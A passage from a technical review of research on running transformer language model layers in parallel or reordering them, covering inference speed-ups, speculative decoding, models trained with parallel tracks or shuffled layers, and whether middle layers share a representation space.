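The MLP of layer k+1 thus receives the attention output of layer k, as it does with bypassing in CQIL. But the MLP of layer k now also receives the attention output of layer k+1, which it never received during training. Calvo González and colleagues were surprised that this works on models not trained for it.

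The two MLPs also share one normalization, whose weights are the average of the two originals. This gave lower perplexity than keeping separate normalizations. Averaging is safer here than for whole layers because normalization in Llama models has one scaling weight per coordinate of the shared stream and no hidden units that could be mismatched.

A pair now needs two synchronizations instead of four. The arithmetic on each GPU stays the same, since tensor parallelism gives it half of each layer and Layer Parallelism gives it the whole of one. In the notation above, two layers take w + 2c under tensor parallelism and w + c as a pair. For Llama 2 7B with 14 layers in pairs, the speed-up is

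(32c + 16w) / (25c + 16w).

This is 1.28 if w is negligible and 1.17 if w equals c, and it approaches 1 as w grows. Calvo González and colleagues measured how long two A100 GPUs took to generate one token after a long text.

| Model | Layers in pairs | Steps in sequence | Ratio of steps | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14 | 32 → 25 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 18 | 32 → 23 | 1.39 | 1.38 |
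| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 28 → 23 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16 | 28 → 20 | 1.40 | 1.35 |

The speed-ups almost equal the ratio of steps, which implies that w was tiny and fixed costs took up nearly all the time. Another of their results fits this reading. Paired versions of Llama 2 7B generated 4,096 tokens faster than the unmodified Llama 3.2 3B on the same two GPUs, although Llama 2 7B has more than twice as many parameters. (They also report a lower perplexity for the paired model, but the two models split text into tokens differently, so that comparison means little.)

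The GPUs in these tests were therefore far from busy. The speed-up should shrink when w is larger, as in bigger models or when a server handles many requests at once. Bigger models tolerate more grouping, but they also spend a larger share of their time on arithmetic, where pairing has no advantage over splitting each layer.

Better software would lower c as well. A 30-billion-parameter model trained by Wang and colleagues at Apple gives some idea of how much time synchronization takes in practice. Its eight GPUs synchronize 4 to 16 times less often than under tensor parallelism. In vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, two widely used serving programs, its time per token was 2% to 12% shorter than a standard model's. The model still runs all its layers in sequence, so it avoids only synchronizations, whereas pairing layers also avoids the other overhead of launching a step. The result still suggests that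 1.29 is near the most a frozen 7B model would gain from 14 paired layers.

The 1.29 speedup is also a best case because it comes from one task at the longest text length. The 2025 preprint reports an average of about 1.20 across its tests. The version that Calvo González and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 reports 1.19 for Llama 2 7B, with average benchmark accuracy down by 1.5%.

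Fine-tuning also regains some of the accuracy lost by pairing layers. With 12 layers of Llama 3.2 3B run in pairs, training only those layers for 8,192 steps raised MMLU accuracy from 46.9% to 53.0%. The model then kept 94.4% of the intact model's score, up from 83.6%. Counting only the score above guessing, it kept about 90%, up from 70%. Longer training did not help further.

### Two figures with different baselines

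Zou and colleagues report a latency saving of up to 48.3%, or a speed-up of 1.93. This isn't directly comparable with the 1.29 of Calvo González and colleagues because the baselines differ. Zou and colleagues use the unmodified LLaMA-33B as their baseline and don't state how many GPUs it ran on, but they set the group size by the number of GPUs, and the baseline has a group size of 1. The latency saved also almost exactly matches the steps removed, which implies that each layer of the baseline ran whole on one GPU. The 1.93 is therefore the speed-up of four GPUs over one GPU working at a time, while the 1.29 is the speed-up of two GPUs over the same two GPUs under tensor parallelism.

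Tensor parallelism would also have sped up the CQIL baseline. Wu and colleagues measured a 1.58-fold speedup from splitting Llama-3-70B four ways. If LLaMA-33B gained as much, CQIL would be only about 1.22 times as fast as the tensor-parallel baseline. This calculation mixes two programs and two models, so it illustrates how much the baseline matters but doesn't estimate CQIL's true lead.

Zou and colleagues compared CQIL with the tensor parallelism in DeepSpeed, a widely used library, on LLaMA-13B. Tensor parallelism barely reduced latency for small batches, while CQIL reduced it by a similar proportion at every batch size. They measured each method against its own time on a single GPU, because DeepSpeed includes other optimizations that make direct timing unfair. The comparison therefore shows which method gains more from extra GPUs, but not which one produces a token sooner.

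Neither method reduces the total amount of computation, and Zou and colleagues note that CQIL therefore saves no electricity. With layers in groups of four, CQIL runs LLaMA-33B's 60 layers in 30 steps, so on average only two of the four GPUs are working. Four separate copies of the model on the same GPUs could serve four times as many requests as one copy, while CQIL serves 1.93 times as many. Grouping layers makes sense when one user's wait matters more than the total cost of serving all users.

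Deleting a layer also removes one step, and it uses less memory and needs no second GPU. However, Calvo González and colleagues found that deleting a layer raises perplexity more than running two layers in parallel. A developer with idle GPUs would prefer pairing, but one who is short of GPUs has a reason to delete a layer and accept the larger increase in perplexity.

### Parallel drafts with exact outputs

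Speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small draft model write the next few tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The draft model could use parallel layers, since the check keeps their errors from reaching the user. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the draft model gave it q, the check keeps the token with probability min(1, p/q). After the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens for which p is greater than q, in proportion to p − q.

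This rule reproduces the large model's probabilities exactly, whatever the draft model does. Suppose the large model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The draft model proposes A 80% of the time and the check keeps 75% of those proposals, so A comes out 60% of the time. The draft model proposes B the other 20% of the time, and the check always keeps it. In the remaining 20% of cases, the check rejects A and replaces it with B, which brings B to 40%. A worse draft model only slows generation, because the check rejects more of its proposals.

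Wu and colleagues use this freedom to run the draft model's layers in parallel. On a machine with eight GPUs, the large model gains from tensor parallelism and the small one doesn't, so seven GPUs stand idle during drafting, which takes up to two-thirds of the total time. EasySpec puts up to four consecutive attention sublayers on different GPUs and feeds them all the stream from the start of the group, h₁. The MLPs then run in the normal order:

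h′ᵢ = hᵢ + Aᵢ(h₁)

hᵢ₊₁ = h′ᵢ + Fᵢ(h′ᵢ).

This alters the computation less than pairing does, because each MLP still receives the output of every earlier sublayer in its group and only attention uses an outdated input. In Llama-3-8B, the groups cover every layer except the first and last, which reduces the number of attention steps from 32 to 10. Wu and colleagues found that even this approximation fails for the first layer, whose input differs too much from that of later layers.

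Attention reads stored vectors for all earlier tokens, known as the key-value cache, so an approximate vector for one token affects every later one, and the errors would build up if left uncorrected. After each check, EasySpec discards the approximate entries and runs the accepted tokens through the draft model again in the normal layer order. The GPU processes these tokens together, so the pass takes about as long as one ordinary token, and it also produces the first token of the next draft.

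The table shows seconds per 100 tokens as Wu and colleagues added one technique after another. An 8B model drafts tokens for Llama-3-70B, and a 7B model does so for Qwen2-72B. The largest speed-up in the paper is in the column for HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Technique | Llama-3-70B on MMLU | Qwen2-72B on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 11.61 | 12.14 |
| With tensor parallelism | 7.57 | 7.65 |
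| With speculative decoding | 5.67 | 4.17 |
| With several drafts at once | 4.11 | 3.53 |
| With layer-parallel drafting | 3.44 | 2.91 |

Most of the headline speed-up of 4.17 comes from techniques that already existed, since it compares the top and bottom rows of the second column. Parallel layers account only for the gain in the last row, a factor of 1.19 in the first column and 1.21 in the second. On MMLU they cut the drafting time from 2.52 to 1.70 seconds, but the share of accepted drafts fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which meant more checking by the large model. Across all tests, drafting became up to 1.62 times as fast and acceptance fell by at most seven percentage points.

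The main alternative is a specially trained draft model, such as EAGLE-2's one-layer drafter. EAGLE-2 was about as fast as EasySpec on Llama-3-70B, but its drafter transferred badly to Llama-3.3-70B. There, EAGLE-2 produced 19 to 27 tokens per second, while EasySpec produced 28 to 34 with a draft model that had no special training.

Bajpai and colleagues vary the number of layers run at once depending on the input. Their method runs up to ten layers in parallel on the current state of the residual stream. It then compares each layer's output with that state and keeps the outputs before the first one whose cosine similarity to it is below 0.95. An update perpendicular to the stream reaches this threshold when it is about a third as long as the stream, which is close to the average relative update in models of this size. The next group starts from the last output kept.

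As the paper describes it, the method is closer to skipping layers than to running them in parallel. Each layer's output is the shared input plus that layer's update, and the method keeps only the last accepted output. When it accepts all ten layers, it discards the updates of nine. Adding up all the updates would take almost no extra computation, since the GPU has already produced them, but Bajpai and colleagues did not try it.

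Their method was still faster than EasySpec in every comparison in the paper. With a 4B Qwen model drafting for a 30B one on MMLU, it made generation 2.77 times as fast as without speculative decoding, compared with 2.49 times for EasySpec and 2.05 times for ordinary speculative decoding. Across five benchmarks and two pairs of models, their method was 1.06 to 1.18 times as fast as EasySpec.

There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. On the MATH benchmark with Qwen, overall speed and drafting speed both rose by a factor of 1.71 over ordinary speculative decoding, even though acceptance fell. Equal gains would require the large model's checks to take no time. The test system was also slow. Its 4B draft model needed about 30 seconds per 100 tokens, while the 8B model of Wu and colleagues needed under three. Fixed overhead probably takes up most of the time in such a system, and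 running layers together removes that overhead.

None of these papers reports that a serving system has adopted its method. Zou and colleagues built theirs on PyTorch and the Hugging Face library, and Wu and colleagues wrote their own system. Only Wang and colleagues tested their method in established serving software, and that method needs a model trained from the start to run in parallel.

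## Models trained with parallel or reorderable layers

The experiments on frozen models measure how much layers come to depend on their order during ordinary training. Developers can instead choose an arrangement first and train the weights to suit it. If the resulting model works well, that shows a transformer can learn to use that arrangement, but it isn't evidence that the layers of Llama 2 are independent.

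The layers of a standard transformer share one design and usually start with random weights drawn from the same distribution, so shuffling them before training produces a statistically equivalent model. Any dependence on layer order must therefore develop during training, and changes to the design or training procedure could make it stronger or weaker.

### Attention and MLP on the same input

The mildest change keeps the layers in sequence but runs the two sublayers of each layer at the same time. With A for attention and F for the MLP, the two designs are

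serial: y = x + A(LN₁(x)) + F(LN₂(x + A(LN₁(x))))

parallel: y = x + A(LN(x)) + F(LN(x)).

The parallel design applies summed parallel execution to two sublayers instead of two layers. This removes the cross-term between attention and the MLP in each layer.

Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki used this design in GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, adopted it almost unchanged for an open 20-billion-parameter model with 44 layers. They meant to share one normalization between the two sublayers, as GPT-J does, but a mistake in their code gave each sublayer its own. They noticed too late to restart training, but small experiments showed no difference in performance. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from April 2022, also has parallel sublayers, according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of transformer designs.

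The main reason for the design is speed. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways PaLM gains it. Each layer has one normalization instead of two, which saves time when the chips handle few requests at once. Both sublayers read the same input, so the chips can fuse their input matrices into one large multiplication and their output matrices into another, which uses the hardware better. The more important gain is in communication, because under tensor parallelism a parallel layer needs only one synchronization (an all-reduce), while a serial layer needs two.

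Pope and colleagues timed a serial version of PaLM on 64 of Google's TPU chips as it generated text for 512 requests at once. Each step took 14% longer than in the parallel version. The gap was smaller while the model was reading the prompt, because the chips then divide the work in a way that needs less communication. Black and colleagues report a similar gain for training, a 15% rise in throughput in the code used to train GPT-J.

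There is less evidence on quality. Black and colleagues report that the two designs had comparable loss curves early in training, and Pope and colleagues compared only speed. Neither paper gives a final score for an otherwise identical serial model, so there could still be a small difference at the end of training.

Even so, the early result is very different from the result in a frozen model. Each MLP in Mistral-7B had learned to rely on the output of its own layer's attention, so Mudarisov and colleagues seriously damaged the model by switching only four of its layers to the parallel form. A model trained without this link can learn to send the same information through the next layer's MLP.

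Shuffling can break that detour, which may be why Pythia, whose sublayers also run in parallel, tolerated reordering less well than Llama 2 and Mistral. But a count of the sublayer pairs suggests that this effect should be small. Ten serial layers contain 20 sublayers, and so 190 pairs of an earlier and a later sublayer. Only ten of those pairs lie inside a single layer and keep their order in any shuffle. The explanation works only if these ten pairs matter far more than the average pair, as Mudarisov and colleagues found for a few layers of Mistral-7B. Pythia also differs from the other two models in its training data, so the parallel design may not be the cause. Shuffling the layers of GPT-J or GPT-NeoX-20B, and of a serial model trained on the same text, would help to separate the effects of design and training data.

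### Sublayers in random order

Shuffling whole layers before training doesn't change the model, but shuffling sublayers does, because attention and the MLP do different things. In *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, Press, Smith and Levy (2019) took a 16-layer language model and drew 20 random orders of its 16 attention sublayers and 16 MLPs. They trained a model from scratch in each order on about 100 million words of Wikipedia text. For comparison, they trained the standard alternating model five times with different random starting weights.

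The ordinary model reached an average perplexity of 18.65. Seven of the 20 random orders did at least as well, and the worst reached 20.74, about 0.11 nats per token above the ordinary average. Shuffling ten layers of Llama 2 7B after training raised its loss by 0.38 nats. The models and texts differ, so the two increases aren't strictly comparable, but models clearly adapt well to an order that stays fixed throughout training.

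The best random order reached 18.19, against 18.25 for the best of the five ordinary runs. This is not good evidence that the order itself was better, because the random order was the best of 20 attempts. Press and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern among the successful models, which tended to have more attention in the first half and more MLPs in the second. They then built "sandwich transformers", which begin with k attention sublayers, alternate as usual in the middle, and end with k MLPs.

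With k = 6, five runs averaged a perplexity of 17.98. This is a small improvement over the ordinary order, about 0.04 nats, but it also appeared on held-out test text and on a collection of books. It did not appear in machine translation. The extreme version, with all 16 attention sublayers before all 16 MLPs, reached 18.82, within the range of the runs with the ordinary order.

The extreme version is relevant to GPT-J's parallel design. In a 16-layer model, an MLP evidently does not need to read the output of the attention sublayer just before it, or pass its own output to another attention sublayer, as long as the model is trained that way from the start. Press and colleagues had no explanation for the pattern, and their models were tiny by current standards.

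### Two halves of a model, one token apart

GPT-J and PaLM still run their layers one after another. *StagFormer* (Cutler, Kandoor et al., 2025), a paper from Google, splits a 36-layer model into two stacks of 18 layers that run at the same time.

StagFormer runs the two halves of the stack in parallel and gives the upper half the lower half's output one token late. Both halves start from token i's embedding, and each upper layer has an additional attention sublayer that reads the lower half's final output for every token up to i − 1. Without this sublayer, the upper half could not use anything the lower half computed. The upper half still does not have the lower half's output for token i when it predicts the next token. Running the halves in parallel reduces the effective depth from 36 to 18.

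This loses much less information than ordinary parallel execution. For example, an induction head could still work, because the lower stack has finished processing the earlier tokens by the time the model reaches the current one.

Cutler and colleagues trained StagFormer and two ordinary models on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large mixture of English text.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on the Pile | Average of seven benchmarks |
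|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ordinary layers | 1.6 billion | 4.026 | 41.0 |
| 36 ordinary layers | 2.8 billion | 3.780 | 45.0 |
| StagFormer, two stacks of 18 | 2.9 billion | 3.756 | 47.0 |

StagFormer slightly outperformed the 36-layer model. More than half of its lead on the benchmarks comes from SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, where it scored 44.4 against 36.3. Cutler and colleagues expected the delay to reduce quality somewhat, and they credit the additional attention with making up for it. An ordinary 36-layer model with similar additional attention might therefore do better than both, but they don't report testing one.

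The speed figures are less certain than the quality figures. Cutler and colleagues simulated StagFormer on twice as many chips as the ordinary model and left out the time for communication between the two stacks, which they expect to be small. An ordinary model could also use the additional chips through tensor parallelism, so the comparison favors StagFormer for the same reason that CQIL's comparison favored CQIL. StagFormer's additional attention also needs its own keys and values, which enlarges the key-value cache by 50%.

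A variant uses one set of weights for both stacks, like the models that loop over their layers. It closed much of the gap between the 18-layer and 36-layer models with roughly as many parameters as the 18-layer model.

### Trading layers for parallel work

StagFormer suggests that computation on earlier tokens can stand in for depth on the current one. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, tested a related idea more systematically. Their models contain L layers in sequence, with E smaller networks, or experts, side by side in each layer. The computation per step is roughly

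W ≈ L · E · C(d),

where C(d) is the cost of one expert of width d. For a fixed W, a designer can spend the computation on more layers, more experts per layer or wider experts.

The experts in a layer all read the same shared state, and the model combines their outputs as

(1/√E) Σ hᵢ.

This falls between the summed and averaged forms of parallel execution in the experiments on frozen models, and it keeps the size of the result about the same however many experts there are.

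Anokhin and colleagues compared versions of these models with and without a recurrent link, which feeds the final state of one step into the first layer of the next so that computation can continue across steps. They trained both versions on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets, and on web text.

On Sokoban with the smallest budget, the recurrent version did best with four layers and the non-recurrent version with eight. With the largest budget, the non-recurrent version was still improving at 16 layers, while the recurrent version gained little beyond two to four. The results on text followed the same pattern.

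The non-recurrent results are more relevant to ordinary transformers. These models were trained with parallel experts from the beginning, and adding experts improved them, but at a fixed budget they still needed more sequential layers than the recurrent models did. Depth therefore remains useful even in models trained for parallel execution. The language experiments used only about a billion training tokens, so the best number of layers for a large model could be quite different. Recurrent models of this kind also have to process their training text one token at a time, which is slow.

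### Tracks that meet every few layers

Parallel Track Transformers (Wang et al., Apple, 2026) keep every layer in sequence and divide the model by width into eight narrow transformers, called tracks. Each track runs on its own GPU and has an eighth of the attention heads. The tracks start from the same input and run D layers without communicating. An all-reduce then combines their streams, and every track continues from the combined result.

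Tensor parallelism needs 2L synchronizations for L layers, while this design needs L/D. For the 48-layer model with 30 billion parameters, setting D to 8 reduces the number from 96 to 6. Between synchronizations, a layer can read what its own track has written but not what the other seven tracks have written, so the design drops the cross-terms between tracks.

Wang and colleagues trained ordinary and parallel-track models with the same recipe at three sizes. The table gives percent accuracy on two benchmarks where accuracy fell most in the frozen experiments.

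| Size | Benchmark | Ordinary | D = 2 | D = 4 | D = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6B | MMLU | 56.0 | 54.8 | 51.4 | 36.0 |
| 6B | GSM8K | 31.7 | 34.6 | 31.8 | 27.1 |
| 13B | MMLU | 58.3 | 57.6 | 58.2 | 57.1 |
| 13B | GSM8K | 37.4 | 38.1 | 36.9 | 38.4 |
| 30B | MMLU | 63.0 | 64.6 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
| 30B | GSM8K | 52.3 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 48.8 |

The larger models lost little, and many of the differences rise and fall with D in a way that looks like variation between training runs. The 6B model lost 20 points on MMLU at D = 8, while its scores on HellaSwag and PIQA hardly changed. MMLU also fell the most when Calvo González and colleagues paired the layers of frozen Llama models. The 6B model's loss may have a separate cause, because the 13B model, trained on half as many tokens, has no such drop. Wang and colleagues note that the smaller model is more sensitive but don't explain why.

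Besides the modest reduction in time per generated token, the design cut the wait for the first token by 15% to 30% on eight H100 GPUs. On the vLLM server, total throughput in tokens per second rose by up to 31.9% with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 128, but it fell by about 7% for the version with D = 8 when prompts had 2,048 tokens and answers had 4,096.

Wang and colleagues also combined the tracks with mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs. They say Apple's 2025 report on its foundation models presents the combined design as one of the major advances in the company's server model. This makes it the clearest case of a product using parallel execution across large parts of a model, and the model had to be trained that way.

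### Fine-tuning on shuffled layers

StagFormer and the parallel tracks each have one fixed arrangement of layers. In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) wanted models whose layers would work in any order, so that loosely connected devices could each run a layer and replace one another when some fail. They fine-tuned two pre-trained image classifiers, the 12-layer vision transformers ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B, for up to 20 passes through ImageNet, a set of images in 1,000 classes. For every batch, they drew a new random order of all the layers.

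The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, averaged over five fine-tuned networks. The ordinary models had one more pass of fine-tuning in the normal order.

| Model | Order at test time | Ordinary fine-tuning | LayerShuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | original | 82.61 | 75.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | random | 0.13 | 62.77 |
| DeiT-B | original | 81.16 | 76.57 |
| DeiT-B | random | 0.12 | 66.62 |

Guessing would give 0.1%, so the ordinary models do about as well as chance when their layers run in random order. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Llama 2 results, because Freiberger and colleagues shuffled every layer, including the first, which language models also cannot do without. The layers of a 12-layer network also tend to make larger updates relative to the residual stream than those of a 32-layer one. The result doesn't show how a vision transformer would behave if only its middle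 layers were shuffled.

LayerShuffle raised ViT-B/16's accuracy in random order to 62.77%, but lowered its accuracy in the original order by 7.4 points. Fine-tuned models were still about 12 points more accurate in the original order than in a random one. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this gap to the models having learned the normal order before the shuffling began. A model trained on shuffled layers from scratch might not have this gap, but it might also be less accurate overall.

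Freiberger and colleagues measured the size of what each layer adds to the class token, the position from which the model reads its answer. In the original ViT-B/16, the size of a layer's contribution varied over a similar range wherever the layer was placed. After training with LayerShuffle, layers tended to contribute more near their original position than far from it. They conclude that layers reduce their output when their input is unfamiliar.

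If layers make smaller updates when they are out of place, part of the model's tolerance to reordering comes from misplaced layers acting more like skipped layers. Smaller updates also produce smaller cross-terms, so the remaining layers receive a stream closer to their usual input. In exchange for this tolerance, the model would use less of its capacity in any one order, which fits its loss of accuracy.

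A layer can adjust to its position only if its input contains information about that position. In one variant, Freiberger and colleagues gave each layer its position as an input, which helped ViT-B/16 by less than a point and slightly hurt DeiT-B. In another, they added a small network to each layer to predict the layer's position from its output, and the predictions were right 99.99% of the time. This accuracy is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because training rewarded correct predictions and the layers could have learned to add position information that ordinary models don't contain.

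The shuffled models also tolerate the loss of layers. When only three of the 12 layers were kept, in their original order, LayerShuffle had about 18% accuracy, while a model trained with LayerDrop, a method that skips random layers during training, fell to nearly zero. With nine layers, both were between 70% and 80%, with LayerDrop slightly higher. LayerDrop failed in random order at every number of layers, so training a model to work without some layers does not by itself teach it to handle reordering.

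### Models grown from the middle

LayerShuffle trains models to tolerate changes in layer order, which lowers their accuracy. Kapl and colleagues found a kind of tolerance that appeared as a side effect in models trained by adding layers during training. Their larger model starts with four layers and grows to 24 in five steps. Each step copies four layers from the middle and inserts the copies beside the originals. The copies start out identical to the originals and diverge as training continues.

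They tested two ways of choosing which layers to copy. MIDAS, an existing method, copies the middle block of four layers. Their own version, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact centre of the network, which may span two blocks. Growing a model takes about 23% less computation than training all 24 layers throughout, because the early stages run fewer layers.

Swapping blocks of up to four layers hurt grown models relatively little. Swapping the middle blocks of eight layers reduced the conventional model to guessing, while grown models stayed above chance. Staying above chance doesn't show that the swap is harmless.

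The grown and conventional models have the same pre-norm design, final depth and training data, and differ only in their growth schedule. Their losses on held-out text are almost equal, at 1.96 for the conventional model and between 1.96 and 1.97 for the grown ones. Because such similar models can respond very differently to the same layer swap, the residual form of a transformer cannot be enough to determine how well it tolerates reordering. The evidence covers models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

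Despite this tolerance, the grown models' layers do useful work. On a synthetic task that assigns values to variables, the conventional model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also did better on maths word problems. At the larger size, LIDAS scored 18.6% and the conventional model scored 13.8%.

Grown models are more sensitive to layer order inside a block. Reversing four consecutive layers harmed them far more than swapping small blocks did, and the damage was greatest when the reversed group covered the last two layers of one block and the first two of the next. Experiments that skipped single layers showed that this is because the third layer of each middle block depends directly on nearly all the layers before it, and especially on the second layer of its block. Each block seems to repeat a short procedure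 whose steps must run in order.

Copying explains why whole blocks can be swapped. Kapl and colleagues compared the MLP weights of different blocks and found clear similarity in the grown models, while the cosine similarity in the conventional model was close to zero. Swapping two blocks that compute nearly the same thing changes little, even if each responds strongly to the other's output. The middle layers of Llama 2 probably tolerate swaps for a different reason, which is that their cross-terms are small. A swap test alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

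The near-zero weight similarity in the conventional model would be expected if its hidden units have no common order across layers, which is probably what prevents ordinary layers from being merged by averaging. In a grown model, the units of a copied layer start in the same positions as those of the original. Kapl and colleagues did not test whether this shared origin is enough to make merging work, which could be done by averaging the corresponding layers of two grown blocks and comparing the result with deleting one block.

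## Shared representation space or generic robustness

Small cross-terms may be enough to explain why Llama 2 tolerates shuffling. Sun and colleagues instead conclude that the model's middle layers share a representation space, so each layer can use what the others wrote. The main alternative to their explanation is that a network with small updates is robust to changes like this, whatever its layers encode.

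### The two explanations at their strongest

According to the shared-space explanation, a direction in the residual stream represents the same feature for every middle layer. Suppose layer 12 marks city names by adding a vector d to the stream. Layers 13 to 28 could then all detect cities by checking for d, whichever layer had added it. A shuffled layer would still work because its input represents features with the same directions as in training, even though the input comes from a different layer.

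The claim that the middle layers share a representation space is stronger than the claim that they share the residual stream's coordinates, which the architecture guarantees. Layers 10 and 25 could represent cities along different directions in the stream, with the layers between them converting one representation into the other. Layer 25 would then fail to detect the cities if it ran in layer 10's place.

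According to the generic explanation, the content of the updates doesn't matter. Each update is short compared with the stream, so changing a few of them turns the stream only slightly, and later layers shrink the disturbance further. If δ is the difference between the altered stream and the normal one, and δ is small, the KL divergence of the model's output is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ,

where the matrix G describes how strongly the rest of the model responds to a change in each direction. In the strongest version of generic robustness, G is about the same in every direction, so only the length of δ matters. If the layers rely on a shared code, the directions that carry the code should matter much more than random ones.

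A model can have both a shared representation space and generic robustness, and the dispute is over which of them makes rearrangement possible. Zou and colleagues conclude that language models work as a pipeline in the lower layers, where each layer builds on the one before, and as an ensemble higher up, where layers contribute separately to a common result. They cite the difficulty of running the lower layers in parallel, and the finding that fine-tuning on half a billion tokens restored most of the quality of models with grouped layers.

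The top of the network doesn't fit this picture well, since LLaMA-7B also does worse when its last layer gets out-of-date input. Recovery after fine-tuning shows that a model can learn to run as an ensemble, but this is only weak evidence that it ran as one before. The mixed view also leaves open whether the middle layers share a representation space, because members of an ensemble only have to write something the final layers can use, and they can do that without reading one another's contributions.

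### Cosine similarity between layers

In a small first test on Llama2-7B, Sun and colleagues skipped one layer at a time or swapped it with its neighbour. The model still performed well except when they changed the first or last few layers. They then used text from their benchmarks to measure the average cosine similarity between the residual stream's states at every pair of layers.

In Llama2-7B, the middle layers form one large block of similar states, with about two layers outside it at each end. Even the states of the fourth layer from the bottom are highly similar to those of the fourth from the top. In Llama2-13B, the first layer is separate, the next three form a group, and the last one or two are outside the large middle block. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models have three representation spaces, for the beginning, middle and end layers.

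The measurement was repeated on Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using 100 passages from LAMBADA. The three blocks are already clear at 70 million parameters. The end block is always a single layer, and the beginning block takes up a smaller share of the network as the models grow.

High cosine similarity between hidden states at different layers is weak evidence that the layers share a representation space, because adding small, unrelated updates to the residual stream also produces it. Suppose a stream of norm 100 receives ten random updates of norm 10, all perpendicular to the stream and to one another. Its new norm is √(100² + 10 × 10²) ≈ 104.9, so its cosine similarity with its starting state is 100/104.9 ≈ 0.95. The table gives the similarity for other sizes.

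| Norm of each random update | Similarity after 10 updates | Similarity after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

A useful test would compare the measured matrices with a baseline of this kind, built from each model's own update sizes. Similarity well above the baseline would need another explanation. Sun and colleagues did not make this comparison.

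Cosine similarity can also stay high when the way the states encode information changes. If a residual stream vector of norm 100 contains a component of length 10 that marks a city, and a later layer reverses that component's sign, the cosine similarity between the two states is still 0.98, but a layer that checks for the component would respond in the opposite way.

A few coordinates can also dominate the measurement. In Pythia 12B, one of the models Sun and colleagues measured, Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 introduces two coordinates with very high variance. They dominate the covariance of the residual stream, and removing them reveals a smooth drift with depth. The boundary between the beginning and middle blocks in that model may therefore partly mark where the two coordinates appear.

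Not all transformers have a large middle block of layers with similar states. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) measured cosine similarity between layers' states in DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, after subtracting the average state at each layer. The higher layers formed a plateau of similar states when the model was trained on CIFAR-10. With training on the much larger ImageNet, similarity fell quickly with the distance between layers, and states in distant layers were almost perpendicular.

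Sun and colleagues acknowledge that high cosine similarity only suggests a shared space, and that low similarity is more informative. They put more weight on the match between the similarity matrix for Llama2-7B and the skipping and swapping results, since the layers in the matrix's middle block also tolerate these changes. But small layer updates would produce the same match, because they make neighbouring states similar and also make skipping a layer less harmful.

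### What the rearrangement results favour

The table sets out what each explanation leads one to expect for the main findings.

| Finding | Shared space | Generic robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling does less harm than skipping | Expected, because layers can read unfamiliar inputs | Not expected if content is irrelevant, but expected if updates are useful and cross-terms small |
| Repeating one layer does more harm than skipping | Allowed if the layers do different work, but not specifically expected | Expected if repetition disturbs the stream more than skipping does |
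| Tolerance changes during training | No clear expectation | Harm should follow the size of the updates |
| Reasoning suffers most | Expected if later layers use earlier results | Expected if reasoning leaves less room for error |

Shuffling the middle layers works better than skipping them, which rules out the strongest version of generic robustness, under which shuffling would do no better. Shuffled layers still write something useful, but the final layers may be the only ones that use it. Each update stays in the residual stream until the output, so a middle layer can contribute even if no other middle layer reads its update. Each layer must still be able to process its own input, but that input changes little between nearby positions. The result is therefore good evidence that middle layers can read the stream at several depths, but weaker evidence that they read one another's updates.

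Results from repeating a layer are equally ambiguous, because adding the same update repeatedly can disturb the residual stream more than deleting layers does, whether or not the layers share a representation space.

Sun and colleagues also skipped middle layers in Llama 2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers. Performance declined in much the same way in all three models as the percentage of skipped layers rose. Accumulation predicts this because, if the layers' updates are equal in length and unrelated in direction, skipping a fraction p of the layers removes a vector about √p times as long as the stream, regardless of the model's depth.

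Garcia's measurements of GPT-2 models only partly fit this picture. The lowest replacement distance between two layers falls from 0.099 in the 12-layer model to 0.036 with 24 layers and 0.017 with 36, as expected if updates shrink relative to the residual stream. The trend stops at the 48-layer model, which has only ten pairs of strongly similar neighbours, compared with 26 in the 36-layer model. Layer 13 of the 48-layer model is highly specialized, with a distance of 0.832, and separates two groups of similar layers, a boundary that depth alone would not predict.

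Comparing a model at different stages of training is a better test of the role of update size. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped one layer at a time at each stage. They compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The table shows averages over the skipped layers.

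| Model and stage | Missing update relative to stream | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, step 14,000 | 0.39 | 0.072 |
| Pythia-160M, step 143,000 | 0.59 | 0.122 |
| OLMo-2 7B, 391 billion tokens | 0.39 | 0.023 |
| OLMo-2 7B, 3,896 billion tokens | 0.39 | 0.018 |

In Pythia, the updates grew and skipping a layer did more harm, as generic robustness predicts. In OLMo, the updates stayed the same size, but the harm fell by 23%. For updates of equal relative size, skipping a layer also disturbed the early Pythia model about three times as much as the early OLMo model. Update size therefore explains only part of the harm, and the rest must come from how the remaining layers respond.

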